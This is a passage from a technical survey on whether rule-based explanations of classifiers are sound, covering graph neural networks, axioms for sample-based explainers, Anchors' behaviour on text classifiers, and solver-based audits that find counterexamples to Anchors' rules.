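These soundness results all assume that no weight is negative. Ordinary neural networks can have negative weights, and so can R-GCN, a widely used model for knowledge graphs. R-GCN is a *graph neural network*, which repeatedly updates a list of numbers for each entity using a weighted sum of its neighbours' numbers. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) trained such models on standard benchmarks and examined their weights. They proved that no Datalog rule was sound for the trained models, even though accuracy was often high or nearly perfect. The same was true on benchmarks they had generated from simple Datalog rules, where a model that had learned those rules would have had some sound rules.

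A Datalog conclusion still holds when facts are added to the data, but in a network with negative weights, added facts can lower a score and cancel a prediction. If enough of these facts can outweigh any rule's if-part, no rule is sound for the network. The proof covers all possible datasets, including ones with far more connections than any real database has. A rule that is unsound in this sense may still hold for nearly all the data the model will ever see, which is all the local reading requires.

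Morris and colleagues also looked for outputs with no negative weights leading to them. Adding facts cannot lower such an output, so one can test a candidate rule by running the model on small datasets that contain just the facts in the rule's if-part. Any such dataset on which the model doesn't predict the rule's conclusion is a counterexample. To obtain more of these outputs, they set weights close to zero to exactly zero during training. As they removed more weights, they found more sound rules, but accuracy fell.

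Non-negative weights are no longer enough when a network averages values from neighbours instead of adding them up. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) describes a network that assigns a property to an entity if and only if at least half of its neighbours have it. No formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", can express this condition. First-order logic can express the requirement for two different sick contacts in the extended Datalog rule, but it cannot compare the number of sick contacts with the number of healthy ones.

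Averaging also restricts which rules can be sound. Suppose the network predicts flu for Alice when at least half of her contacts have it. If her only contact is sick, the average is 1 and the network predicts flu. If she gains nine healthy contacts, the average drops to 0.1 and the network no longer predicts flu, although one contact is still sick. Morris and Horrocks use this dilution to prove a theorem about rules that combine "and", "or" and "has at least n neighbours such that". If such a rule is sound for an averaging network with non-negative weights, then everything it derives also follows from simpler sound rules, which mention only the entity's own properties and whether it has any neighbour of a given type, with no condition on what the neighbours are like.

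Rules this simple are easy to verify by running the network once on a dataset with one entity that has the required properties and a single featureless neighbour attached through the required relations. The rule is sound if and only if the network predicts the conclusion. Morris and Horrocks found sound rules by this test, and some were nonsense even though the models scored well on test data. Since a sound rule is guaranteed to be true of the model, one that makes no sense is evidence of a defect in the model.

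A single run is enough only because these networks are so restricted. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis of the general problem for rules about networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero. It shows that deciding whether a set of such rules is free of contradictions, or whether it determines an output for every input, is at least as hard as deciding whether one rule holds. When the conditions can combine arbitrary linear inequalities, these problems are co-NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Two conjunctions of single-feature conditions are still easy to compare, because some input satisfies both exactly when their conditions on each feature are compatible.

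## Proofs about explainers that see only some of the model's answers

The proofs so far start from a model's formula or weights, but Anchors and LORE have only a finite list of inputs and the class the model returned for each. Every rule they produce also matches inputs outside that list.

### How an unseen applicant refutes a rule

Suppose an explainer queries the loan classifier on past applicants but misses the three in a hundred who have both a job and a default, so it sees only six of the eight kinds of applicant. For each queried applicant, the last column of the table gives the shortest conjunctions that are true of that applicant and consistent with all six answers.

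| Steady job | Savings | Past default | Classifier's output | Queried? | Shortest conjunctions that no answer refutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | grant | yes | job; savings and no default |
| yes | no | no | grant | yes | job |
| no | yes | no | grant | yes | savings and no default |
| no | no | no | deny | yes | no job and no savings |
| no | yes | yes | deny | yes | default |
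| no | no | yes | deny | yes | default; no job and no savings |
| yes | yes | yes | grant | no | |
| yes | no | yes | deny | no | |

Every queried applicant with a steady job got the loan, so "steady job, so grant" has a precision of 100% on the sample. The last row is a counterexample to this rule, and the row above it is a counterexample to "past default, so deny". A stricter precision threshold would not have excluded either rule, because the sample contains no exceptions to them.

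Each of the two unqueried kinds could get either class, so four different classifiers fit the six answers. "Steady job, so grant" holds universally only for the classifier that grants both loans, and "Past default, so deny" only for the one that denies both. The bank's classifier is neither. *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2022) defines a black box in this way, as uncertainty over a set of classifiers compatible with what one knows. Its logic has one operator for "whatever the input" and another for "whichever of these classifiers is the real one". A sample establishes a universal rule only if the rule holds for every input to every compatible classifier.

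This argument applies to every explainer that relies on queries alone. If a rule matches an input that the explainer did not query, some classifier gives the same answers to all the queries but assigns that input a different class. The explainer can therefore prove a rule only by querying every input it matches. A rule with three literals about a model with thirty yes/no features matches 2²⁷ inputs, about 134 million. Background knowledge can rule out some candidate classifiers, but often not enough to prove a rule. Knowing that savings never count against an applicant would rule out one of the four classifiers above but leave both rules unproven.

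### What one might ask of a sample-based explainer

In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) ask which combinations of desirable properties an explainer can have when it sees only some of the model's answers. They assume that there are finitely many features, each with finitely many values, and that the explainer uses the same sample S for every input it explains. For each x in S, the explainer returns a set L(x) of conjunctions. Below, f is the classifier, and E ⊆ x means that every literal in the conjunction E is true of x. Six of their ten axioms matter most here.

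| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Every sampled input has at least one explanation. | L(x) ≠ ∅ |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only literals that are true of the input. | if E ∈ L(x), then E ⊆ x |
| Validity | No sampled input of another class matches the explanation. | if E ∈ L(x), then no y ∈ S has E ⊆ y and f(y) ≠ f(x) |
| Irreducibility | Without any one of its literals, the explanation would match a sampled input of another class. | if E ∈ L(x) and l ∈ E, then some y ∈ S has E∖{l} ⊆ y and f(y) ≠ f(x) |
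| Completeness | The explainer omits a conjunction that is true of the input only if the sample refutes it. | if E ⊆ x and E ∉ L(x), then some y ∈ S has E ⊆ y and f(y) ≠ f(x) |
| Coherence | Explanations of inputs with different classes can never match the same input. | if f(x) ≠ f(x′), E ∈ L(x) and E′ ∈ L(x′), then E ∪ E′ is contradictory |

Validity requires the universal reading to hold only on the sample. Coherence forbids negative overlaps between explanations on all possible inputs, including those nobody has queried. The incompatibilities come from this difference in scope.

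### Two sets of axioms that no explainer can satisfy

Coherence conflicts with Completeness. In the loan sample, no answer refutes "steady job" as an explanation for the applicant who has a job, no savings and no default. Completeness therefore obliges the explainer to return it. For the same reason, the explainer must return "past default" for the applicant who has savings and a default but no job. These two applicants have different classes, and someone with both a job and a default would match both explanations, which Coherence forbids. (Amgoud and colleagues list Feasibility as a third party to this conflict, but the argument does not use it.)

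The second result shows that no explainer satisfies Feasibility, Success, Coherence and Irreducibility together. Returning fewer explanations and choosing them carefully therefore does not solve the problem if the explanations must also be as short as the sample allows.

The proof first shows that Feasibility, Success and Coherence imply Validity. Suppose an explanation E of x also matched a sampled input y of another class. Then y has its own explanation by Success, and that explanation matches y by Feasibility. Both explanations therefore match y, which violates Coherence.

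The applicant with a job, no savings and no default got the loan. The classifier denies a sampled applicant who differs from her only in having no job, so every valid explanation of her loan must mention the job. "Steady job" is valid by itself, so Irreducibility rules out adding any other literal, and Success requires the explainer to return "steady job". The applicant with savings, a default and no job differs from a sampled applicant who got the loan only in having a default, so "past default" is the only candidate for him. The explainer must therefore return both explanations, and they clash.

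Amgoud and colleagues prove the result with an even smaller sample, which has two yes/no features but three classes. The input (no, yes) is in class 0, (yes, no) is in class 1 and (no, no) is in class 2. The only irreducible explanation of (no, yes) is "the second feature is yes", and the only one of (yes, no) is "the first feature is yes". Both explanations match the unsampled input (yes, yes).

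These theorems hold for any sample-based explainer that returns conjunctions, whatever kind of model it explains. An explainer satisfies an axiom only if it does so for all classifiers and all samples, so one sample that produces a conflict is enough for the proof, and other samples may produce none. If S contains every possible input, the conflict between Coherence, Success and short explanations disappears, because every valid conjunction is then sufficient. But testing a conjunction against all possible inputs is co-NP-complete, whereas testing it against a sample of m inputs with n features takes on the order of mn steps.

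Short explanations are also unstable. If the explainer then queries an applicant with a job, a default and no savings, "steady job" is no longer valid. The only irreducible explanation for the applicant with a job, no savings and no default becomes "job and no default". Amgoud and colleagues prove that no explainer satisfying Feasibility, Validity, Success and Irreducibility can guarantee that it will keep its existing explanations when the sample grows.

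### Envelopes

One solution is to give up Success and leave some applicants without an explanation, as some earlier explainers do. Amgoud and colleagues prefer to give up Irreducibility, because legislators want people to receive an explanation and wrong ones don't help them much.

Their coherent explainers use one set of conjunctions, called an *envelope*, for the whole sample. Each conjunction must be a valid explanation of some sampled input, each sampled input must match at least one conjunction, and no possible input may match two conjunctions that explain different classes. To explain an input x, the explainer returns the conjunctions in the envelope that x matches. An explainer satisfies Feasibility, Success and Coherence if and only if it has this form.

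An envelope always exists because the sample itself is one. Each input, written out in full, is its own explanation. These explanations can never contradict each other, but they only repeat the input, so Amgoud and colleagues describe two more useful constructions.

The *irrefutable explainer* collects all the valid conjunctions and discards every one that could clash with a valid conjunction for another class. In the loan example it discards "steady job" and "past default". The shortest conjunctions that remain are "job and no default" and "savings and no default" for granting, and "no job and default" and "no job and no savings" for denying. All four are sufficient for the real classifier. "Job and savings" is also sufficient, but the explainer discards it because it could clash with the false rule "past default". It discards "no savings and default" for the same reason. None of the remaining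 rules matches an applicant with both a job and a default, so they give no answer for the two kinds of applicant that the explainer missed.

The rules can also become very long. Amgoud and colleagues use a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features and seven classes. In this sample, "gives milk" is a valid explanation for mammals and "has feathers" for birds, but an animal that gave milk and had feathers would match both explanations. An irrefutable explanation of why the antelope is a mammal has 14 conditions, including that it has four legs, a tail and no venom. Removing any of them would make a clash possible.

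The *surrogate explainer* keeps rules short. It trains a decision tree that reproduces the classifier's output on every sampled input, then returns conjunctions that are sufficient for the tree. These rules cannot clash because they all explain the same tree. The antelope's explanation is now "gives milk", and the crow's is "gives no milk and has feathers". For inputs outside the sample, the tree's class is a guess. A tree for the loan sample could split on the job first and predict "grant" for every applicant who has a steady one. The surrogate explainer would then return "steady job, so grant", which is an optimistic rule about the real classifier.

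Amgoud and colleagues prove that every envelope has a surrogate, a classifier that agrees with the model on the whole sample and makes all the envelope's conjunctions sufficient. They concede that the choice of surrogate is essentially arbitrary. Coherence therefore guarantees that the rules are true of some classifier that fits the sampled answers, but that classifier may not be the model in use. Even the irrefutable explainer can return a rule that is false of the model. For example, if the model computes "exclusive or" and the sample contains only (no, no) and (no, yes), the explainer returns "the second input is no" as a reason for the output "no". The unsampled input (yes, no) refutes this rule because the model's output there is "yes".

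Both constructions run in polynomial time, although the bound for testing an irrefutable explanation grows with the square of the sample size. An explainer that works from all possible inputs is also coherent and can recover every sufficient conjunction, but it is intractable in general. Amgoud and colleagues left open how many of these conjunctions a fast coherent explainer could recover. They mention using constraints on the inputs as one idea. For example, if no animal can both produce milk and have feathers, the two short rules never conflict on a real animal.

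Fourteen conditions are a lot to read just to avoid a contradiction about a feathered mammal. The surrogate's rules are short, but they never contradict each other, so no contradiction would warn the reader if one of them were false.

### What Anchors returns for simple text classifiers

Amgoud and colleagues attribute the incorrect rules that Anchors sometimes produces to the incompatibility of Success, Coherence and irreducible explanations. As stated, their theorem does not cover Anchors, because Anchors draws a new sample for each input and accepts rules that have some exceptions. Those two features are enough to explain why its rules can be false.

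Results about Anchors in particular need an analysis of its sampling. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) derive what the method returns for text classifiers so simple that one knows which words matter. The results concern this one algorithm, under assumptions about how the classifier reads text. Each document becomes a list of numbers, one per word in the vocabulary, by a scheme called TF-IDF:

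value of word j = m_j × v_j, with v_j = log((N + 1)/(N_j + 1)) + 1

Here m_j is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in a reference collection, and N_j is the number of those that contain the word. Rare words count for more, and word order does not matter. The official version of Anchors replaces words with a placeholder that is not in the vocabulary, so replacing a word amounts to deleting that occurrence. Each deletion happens with probability one half, independently of the others.

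The proofs replace the step-by-step search with an exhaustive one, which checks every set of words in the document, keeps those with a precision of at least 0.95, and picks the shortest, breaking ties by highest precision. Lopardo and colleagues prove that, for this version with exact precisions, a word the classifier ignores never appears in the rule, because removing it would shorten the rule without changing its precision. The real program lacks this guarantee. When they ran it 100 times on a classifier that gave the word "indie" a weight of zero, "indie" still appeared in four of the ten rules it returned most often.

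**Required words.** Suppose a classifier labels a review positive exactly if it contains both "very" and "good". For a short review such as "Food is very good!", Anchors returns both words, which is correct. But if "very" occurs m times and the rule contains only "good", the altered copy is still positive unless all m occurrences disappear. The precision of "good" alone is therefore

1 − (1/2)^m

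With four occurrences this is 93.75%, below the threshold, so the rule needs both "good" and "very". With five it is 96.9%, so the shorter rule passes and "very" drops out. In 100 runs of the real program, "very" disappeared at five occurrences with high probability. The resulting rule, "contains 'good', so positive", is optimistic because the classifier rejects every review that has "good" without "very".

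When the classifier requires more words, the exhaustive version keeps those that occur least often and leaves out as many of the others as the threshold allows. If one required word occurs six times, another five times and a third once, the rule consists of the third word alone, because leaving out the first two still gives a precision of 63/64 × 31/32, or 95.4%. (The formula printed in the proposition omits the word counts, but the proof includes them.) Even with a threshold of 0.99, a single required word could be left out if it occurred at least seven times. The problem comes from deleting each occurrence of a word separately. LIME, a related explainer, deletes them all together, and with that sampling "good" alone would have a precision of 50% however often "very" occurred.

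How often this matters depends on text length. Lopardo and colleagues examined restaurant reviews that average 11 words, where a word rarely occurs more than three times, and Yelp reviews that average 133 words, where some words occur more than ten times.

Another classifier answers "positive" if a review contains both "not" and "bad", or contains "good". For a review with all three words, the exhaustive version returns "good" alone. This is a sufficient conjunction, but the reader does not learn that "not" and "bad" together also produce a positive label. The real program does not break ties by precision, so it could also return just "not" if "bad" and "good" together occur at least five times, even though that rule would be false, because it would still pass the threshold.

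A linear classifier multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Lopardo and colleagues approximate the precision of a rule with a normal distribution. They prove that, under a condition on the constant, an exhaustive search using this approximation selects only words with positive weights. The search adds these words in order of weight times v_j, using every occurrence of one word before moving on to the next, until the rule meets the threshold.

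The bound on the gap between the approximation and the true precision is smallest when all words are equally influential and equally frequent. It is then about 7.15/√d for a document with d different words, so a document would need more than 20,000 different words to bring it below the tolerance of 0.05. The case for using the approximation on real reviews therefore rests on simulations, in which it fitted well even for small d.

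Lopardo and colleagues also compared the real program's rules with the predicted ranking. The table shows the overlap between the words in each rule and the same number of top-ranked words, measured as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. For neural networks, they replaced each word's weight with the slope of the network's output with respect to that word. They don't prove that this works for networks.

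| Classifier and documents | Restaurant reviews | Yelp reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (linear), all positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Logistic (linear), confidence below 75% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 10-layer network, all positive predictions | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10-layer network, confidence below 75% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The prediction holds fairly well when the classifier is unsure, but poorly for linear classifiers on longer reviews when the test includes all positive predictions. Lopardo and colleagues attribute the gap to the program choosing at random among passing rules when a classification is easy. The words in the rule are then weak evidence of which words have the most influence.

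Even a rule made of the most influential words may not be sufficient. With this sampling, Anchors deletes words but never adds any, so it does not test what happens when a review contains both "great" and "terrible". If a linear classifier gives any word a negative weight, and TF-IDF values are defined as above, without rescaling for document length, then repeating that word often enough outweighs every positive word in the rule. For such a classifier, every rule that only requires certain words to be present is optimistic.

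## Checking rules against every possible input with logical solvers

Lopardo and colleagues could prove that certain anchors were optimistic because their text classifiers were simple enough to analyse by hand. For a model with hundreds of interacting conditions, a *logical solver* can do the analysis once someone has written the model as a formula. The solver searches for an input that matches a rule but that the model assigns to a different class, and either returns one or proves that none exists.

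Take the version of the loan classifier that adds one point each for a job, savings and a clean record, and grants the loan at two points or more. Write j, s and c for the three facts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. To test "steady job, so grant", the solver looks for values that satisfy

j = 1 and j + s + c ≤ 1

The only solution is s = 0 and c = 0, which describes an applicant with a job, a past default and no savings. To test "job and savings, so grant", the solver adds the condition s = 1. No solution then exists, because the job and savings are already worth two points. This proves the rule for every possible applicant without checking each one.

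In the worst case, every known method for this search still takes exponential time. But a solver can discard large groups of inputs in one step, and it often finishes in a fraction of a second on models of moderate size.

### A tree ensemble written as constraints

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, applied this idea to *boosted trees*, one of the most widely used kinds of classifier. A boosted-tree model has one or more small decision trees for each class, and each leaf holds a number instead of a class. The model adds up the numbers from each class's trees and predicts the class with the highest total.

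The translation needs a yes/no variable for each feature, a number r for the contribution of each tree, and a number v for the total of each class. Every path from a root to a leaf becomes an if-then constraint. A tree that only asks whether an animal has a tail has two paths, so it becomes

- if tail, then r₁ = −0.0547
- if not tail, then r₁ = 0.0079

For each class, one more equation sets v to the sum of that class's r values. A feature with several possible values, such as occupation, gets one yes/no variable for each value and a constraint that exactly one of them is true. For a numerical feature, each comparison that occurs in a tree, such as "age is below 40", gets a yes/no variable.

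Let M stand for all these constraints together. To check a rule with the if-part E and the class j, the program asks the solver for a solution to

E and M and (v_i ≥ v_j for some other class i)

If no satisfying assignment exists, no input that matches E can get another class, so E is a sufficient conjunction. If one exists, its feature values give a counterexample. One solver call therefore shows whether a rule is optimistic. Ignatiev and colleagues used Z3, a solver for formulas that mix logical conditions with linear arithmetic.

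### A toad that matches a rule for reptiles

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the check on the zoo data with a tiny model that has one tree per class and one question per tree. The table shows the whole model and the scores it assigns to a pit viper and a toad.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 | **0.0079** |
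| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | Gives milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | **0.0290** | −0.0445 |

The model classifies the pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explains this with the rule "no hair, no milk, not toothed and no fins, so reptile". The toad is also recorded in the same dataset as having no hair, milk, teeth or fins, but the model classifies it as an amphibian, so the rule is optimistic.

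Two of the four literals have no effect on the model's prediction, because the model doesn't use hair or teeth. (The paper prints the third literal once as "not toothed" and once as "toothed", but the check gives the same result either way.) Such literals can still get into an anchor. If the altered copies resemble real animals, a literal about teeth may exclude some that differ from the pit viper in features the model does use, which raises the measured precision.

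The other two literals fix the answers about milk and fins, which leaves five questions open and 32 combinations of answers. Half of these combinations include feathers, and the model classifies all 16 as birds. Of the rest, it classifies the 8 with six legs as bugs and the 4 with neither six legs nor a backbone as invertebrates. That leaves four combinations of tail and venom. The model returns "reptile" for three of them and "amphibian" for the one with neither. If all combinations were equally common, the rule's precision would be 3/32, or about 9%.

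### Repairing the rule

The solver can also help correct a rule it has refuted. The program starts from the full description of the pit viper, which is sufficient because it matches nothing else, and deletes one literal at a time. After each deletion, the solver checks whether another class has become possible. If so, the program puts the literal back. To stay close to the original explanation, the program first tries deleting the literals that are not in Anchors' rule.

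For the pit viper, "no feathers" has to stay in the rule because a feathered animal would score 0.2853 as a bird. The backbone and the number of legs have to stay for similar reasons. "Venomous" can be removed. Without venom the reptile score drops to −0.0445, but reptile still wins because no other class exceeds −0.0537 as long as the remaining literals hold. With "venomous" removed, "tail" has to stay, since an animal with neither tail nor venom is classified as an amphibian. The repair keeps "no milk" and "no fins" from Anchors' rule and removes "no hair" and "not toothed". The repaired rule is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail, so reptile".

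The rule has six literals, compared with four in Anchors' rule, and it holds for every possible input. It is also an abductive explanation, because dropping any one of the six would allow the classifier to predict another class. If the program had tried to delete "tail" before "venomous", it would have kept "venomous" instead of "tail", and that rule would be equally valid. The method needs only one solver call per literal, but it does not guarantee the smallest possible change to Anchors' rule, which is harder to find.

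The repaired rule correctly describes the model's outputs but is a poor guide to how the model computes them. The reptile tree tests only for venom, which the rule leaves out. The rule's six literals instead limit the scores of the six competing classes.

The same deletion procedure, which goes back to *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2019) by the same three authors, can also produce an explanation from scratch. For a bear, it leaves only the literal "gives milk". Milk adds 0.3615 to the mammal score, more than any other class can reach, so the rule would hold even for a milk-giving animal with feathers. The sample-based explainer of Amgoud and colleagues needed 14 conditions to make sure that such an imaginary animal could not break its rule, but a solver with this model's formula can do so with one. Rules verified this way also never contradict each other.

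### The 2019 audit

Ignatiev and colleagues then checked anchors for more realistic models on five datasets. Adult contains census data for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Lending contains loans from the Lending Club website, some of which turned out bad. Recidivism covers people released from North Carolina prisons in 1978 and 1980. Compas comes from a controversial tool for scoring defendants, and german contains data on credit applicants.

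For each dataset, they trained a model on 80% of the data with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. Each model had 50 trees per class, with at most three questions on any path. Larger models were not significantly more accurate. They ran Anchors on every distinct input in the data and checked each resulting rule with the solver. They repaired the optimistic rules and tested whether any literal could be removed from the others.

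| Dataset | Features | Inputs explained | Optimistic anchors | Mean length of anchor | Mean length after repair or trimming | Mean length of shortest sufficient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 5,579 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Lending | 9 | 4,414 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 3,696 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Compas | 11 | 778 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| German | 21 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

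On four of the five datasets, at least 80% of anchors had a counterexample. At most 1.7% of anchors contained superfluous literals, so the usual fault was that a rule left out something the prediction depended on. Ignatiev and colleagues also tested LIME, reinterpreting its output as a set of features. Between 24.0% and 94.1% of its explanations were optimistic, even though they had given LIME the length of a correct explanation.

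Rule lengths help explain why lending is the exception. A sufficient rule for lending needs only 1.4 literals on average, so one or two features determine most predictions and a short rule has a good chance of being right. On the german data, a repaired rule needs nine literals, while the average anchor has about two.

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reprints these five percentages for Anchors in a table, as evidence that most explanations of this kind are not sufficient for the prediction. The figures come from the 2019 experiment, not a new one.

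### Counting the exceptions

The verdict "optimistic" treats a rule with one exception in a million inputs like a rule that fails half the time. A solver can look for further counterexamples by excluding each one it has found and searching again, but this becomes impractical when there are billions. *Model counting* estimates how many solutions a formula has without listing them. ("Model" here is the logicians' word for a solution.)

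Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues used it to measure the precision of anchors in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, also from 2019. They worked with *binarized neural networks*, whose weights and signals between layers are all either −1 or 1. Each neuron in effect counts the inputs that match its weights and compares the count with a threshold, so the whole network can be translated into yes/no constraints. Even small networks produce large formulas. The network for the adult data had about 25 neurons per layer and needed some 50,000 variables and 202,000 constraints.

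The precision of an anchor A is then a quotient of two counts:

(number of inputs that match A and get the rule's class) / (number of inputs that match A)

Narodytska and colleagues compared this quotient with the precision that Anchors reported for 300 inputs from each of three datasets. The reported precision averaged over 0.99.

| Dataset | Mean gap, all matching inputs | Mean gap, only inputs near the one explained |
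|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Precision over all matching inputs was therefore roughly 0.65 on adult, 0.74 on recidivism and 0.86 on lending. An input counted as near if it differed from the original in at most half of the features that the rule left free. This definition is generous, since with eight free yes/no features it includes 163 of the 256 matching inputs.

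The counts are approximate. At the settings used, the counting program guarantees only that each count has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true value, which is too loose to establish gaps of this size. Narodytska and colleagues rely instead on earlier tests of the program, in which the typical error was about 4%.

The lending results from the two studies may differ because the classifiers depend on different numbers of features. Only 3.0% of the anchors for the boosted trees had any counterexample, while the anchors for the neural network lost 13 points of precision. A later comparison of the shortest sufficient rules on the lending data found an average of 2.0 literals for boosted trees and 4.4 for a binarized network. The 3.0% therefore applies only to Anchors with one particular model, and another classifier trained on the same loans could give a much worse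 figure.

### What Anchors promises

A defender of Anchors can object that the audit tests for a property that Ribeiro and colleagues never claimed for the method. In their abstract, they put "sufficient" in quotation marks and call the conditions local, with guarantees that hold with high probability. A rule that leaves eight yes/no features free covers 256 inputs. If all are equally likely, a 95% precision threshold allows up to 12 exceptions, because 244/256 is 95.3%. The audit labels a rule "optimistic" if it has even one exception, which would leave this rule 99.6% precise. So 99.7% of a dataset's anchors can be optimistic even if every anchor meets its precision threshold.

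Marques-Silva replies that Ribeiro and colleagues also describe an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features do not matter. If that is true, he argues, every anchor should pass the solver's test. The dispute is over whether the rules should be read as holding for every possible input or only locally. The audit refutes most of them on the first reading and none on the second. A loan applicant who reads "past default, so deny" cannot tell which reading applies.

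The objection is weaker against the counting study, where the exceptions often far exceeded 5%. But that study doesn't show that Anchors fails to meet its precision guarantee either. Narodytska and colleagues treat their quotient as the precision that Anchors defines, which is correct only if all matching inputs are equally likely. Anchors instead draws the free values from real rows, so a rule can have a precision of 0.99 by its measure and 0.65 by theirs, with both figures correct. The gap does show that the reported precision can't be assumed to hold for inputs that occur in different proportions, for example when a bank starts lending in another country.

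There is also a mathematical argument that a rule with a few exceptions differs in kind from a rule with none. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls an explanation informative if knowing it narrows down which functions the model could be, as measured by Rademacher complexity (how well a set of functions can fit random labels). For decision trees of unlimited depth, anchors are informative only if their precision is exactly 1, because a very deep tree can have extremely small leaves. Suppose an anchor holds for 99% of a continuous region. For any finite list of other inputs in the region, some deep tree places all of them in the exceptional 1%, so the anchor doesn't constrain the model's predictions for those inputs.

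If a tree's depth is limited, even imperfect anchors are informative. A tree with at most K questions on a path has no more than 2^K leaves, so it can't scatter exceptions as finely as a tree of unlimited depth. How informative a 95% rule is therefore depends partly on the model's complexity, which the user of an opaque classifier often does not know.

### Inputs that cannot occur

A second complaint about the solver's verdicts is that many of the counterexamples could never exist. In the zoo model, one of the 29 combinations that refute the reptile rule has feathers, six legs and no backbone. In the adult data, a solver can return an unmarried husband. Marques-Silva acknowledges that his table assumes that every input is possible. The toad is a real counterexample, but we can't tell from it how common real ones are.

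Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, a different group from the one behind MAnchors, address this with *input constraints*. These are statements about the features alone, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". If φ stands for all the constraints, a conjunction E now counts as sufficient when

every input that matches E and satisfies φ gets the class

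The solver receives φ as an additional condition, so it can no longer return an unmarried husband as a counterexample. Every rule that was sufficient before remains so, and some rules become sufficient because all their counterexamples were impossible inputs.

Yu and colleagues obtained the constraints from the training data. They removed the class column, treated each feature in turn as the class, and used a solver to list rules of at most five literals that predict its value without exception. This gave an average of 1,964 constraints per dataset. They then repeated the check of Anchors on 62 datasets, made from 24 originals by dividing numerical features into different numbers of intervals.

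| Classifier | Sufficient anchors, all inputs allowed | Sufficient anchors, with constraints | Shortest sufficient rule on adult, all inputs allowed | Shortest sufficient rule on adult, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 24.03% | 73.85% | 7.46 literals | 3.65 literals |
| Boosted trees | 13.85% | 73.0% | 5.02 literals | 2.84 literals |
| Binarized network | 6.57% | 70.1% | 7.51 literals | 3.00 literals |

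A decision list is a series of if-then rules in which the first matching rule applies. For boosted trees, the share of optimistic anchors falls from 86% to 27% with the constraints. Most failures in the unconstrained test therefore depended on feature combinations that the training data rule out. But 26% to 30% of anchors still have a counterexample that satisfies every constraint.

Whether 27% is closer to the truth than 86% depends on how accurate the constraints are. The mining procedure can't distinguish impossible combinations from rare ones, since either may be missing from the training data. Yu and colleagues report that more than 99% of held-out rows satisfied the average constraint, but the solver rejects an input if it breaks even one. If a dataset has 2,000 constraints and each fails for 1% of new people, a new person breaks 20 of them on average. The failures may be concentrated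 in a few unusual people, but the solver would still wrongly reject those people as impossible. Discarding constraints that fail on held-out data, as Yu and colleagues suggest, reduces this risk.

Constraints can also make a sufficient rule misleading. Yu and colleagues give an abstract example that uses the same function as the loan classifier. In loan terms, suppose every applicant with a past default also had a job and savings. All of them would get the loan, so "past default, so grant" would be a correct abductive explanation under that constraint, even though a default only ever counts against an applicant. To let readers judge such cases, Yu and colleagues provide a procedure that finds which constraints an explanation relies on by removing them one at a time and checking whether the rule still holds.

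Input constraints also affect advice about how to change a decision. A *contrastive explanation* is a smallest set of features whose change can alter the prediction. Without constraints, the solver may report that a separated man would be classified as a high earner if only his marital status changed to "married", even though his recorded relationship, "not in family", would not fit a married man. With the constraint, both features have to change. Many of the one-feature changes that seem to flip a prediction are impossible in practice, and on some inputs the constraints increased the smallest set from one feature to 14 or 15.

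The audit figures date from 2019 and 2022, and several recent papers that rerun Anchors or compare it with solver-made rules have measured other things. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the original Anchors experiments with three datasets and four kinds of model, and found negative overlaps in every case. Every such overlap involves at least one optimistic rule, so the fault persists, but the experiment does not measure what share of anchors have it. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) compares Anchors with solver-made explanations only for speed and length. The audit percentages are best read as results for particular small models, not as a current failure rate for Anchors in general.

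### What a guaranteed rule costs

A solver that can verify rules could also replace Anchors, and for small models it can be faster. In the 2022 experiments, the solver took an average of 2 milliseconds to compute one abductive explanation without constraints for decision lists, where Anchors needed 3.8 seconds. It took 80 milliseconds for boosted trees, compared with 0.35 seconds for Anchors, and 196 milliseconds for binarized networks, compared with 11.4 seconds. The solver works directly on the formula, so it avoids the sampling that makes Anchors slow.

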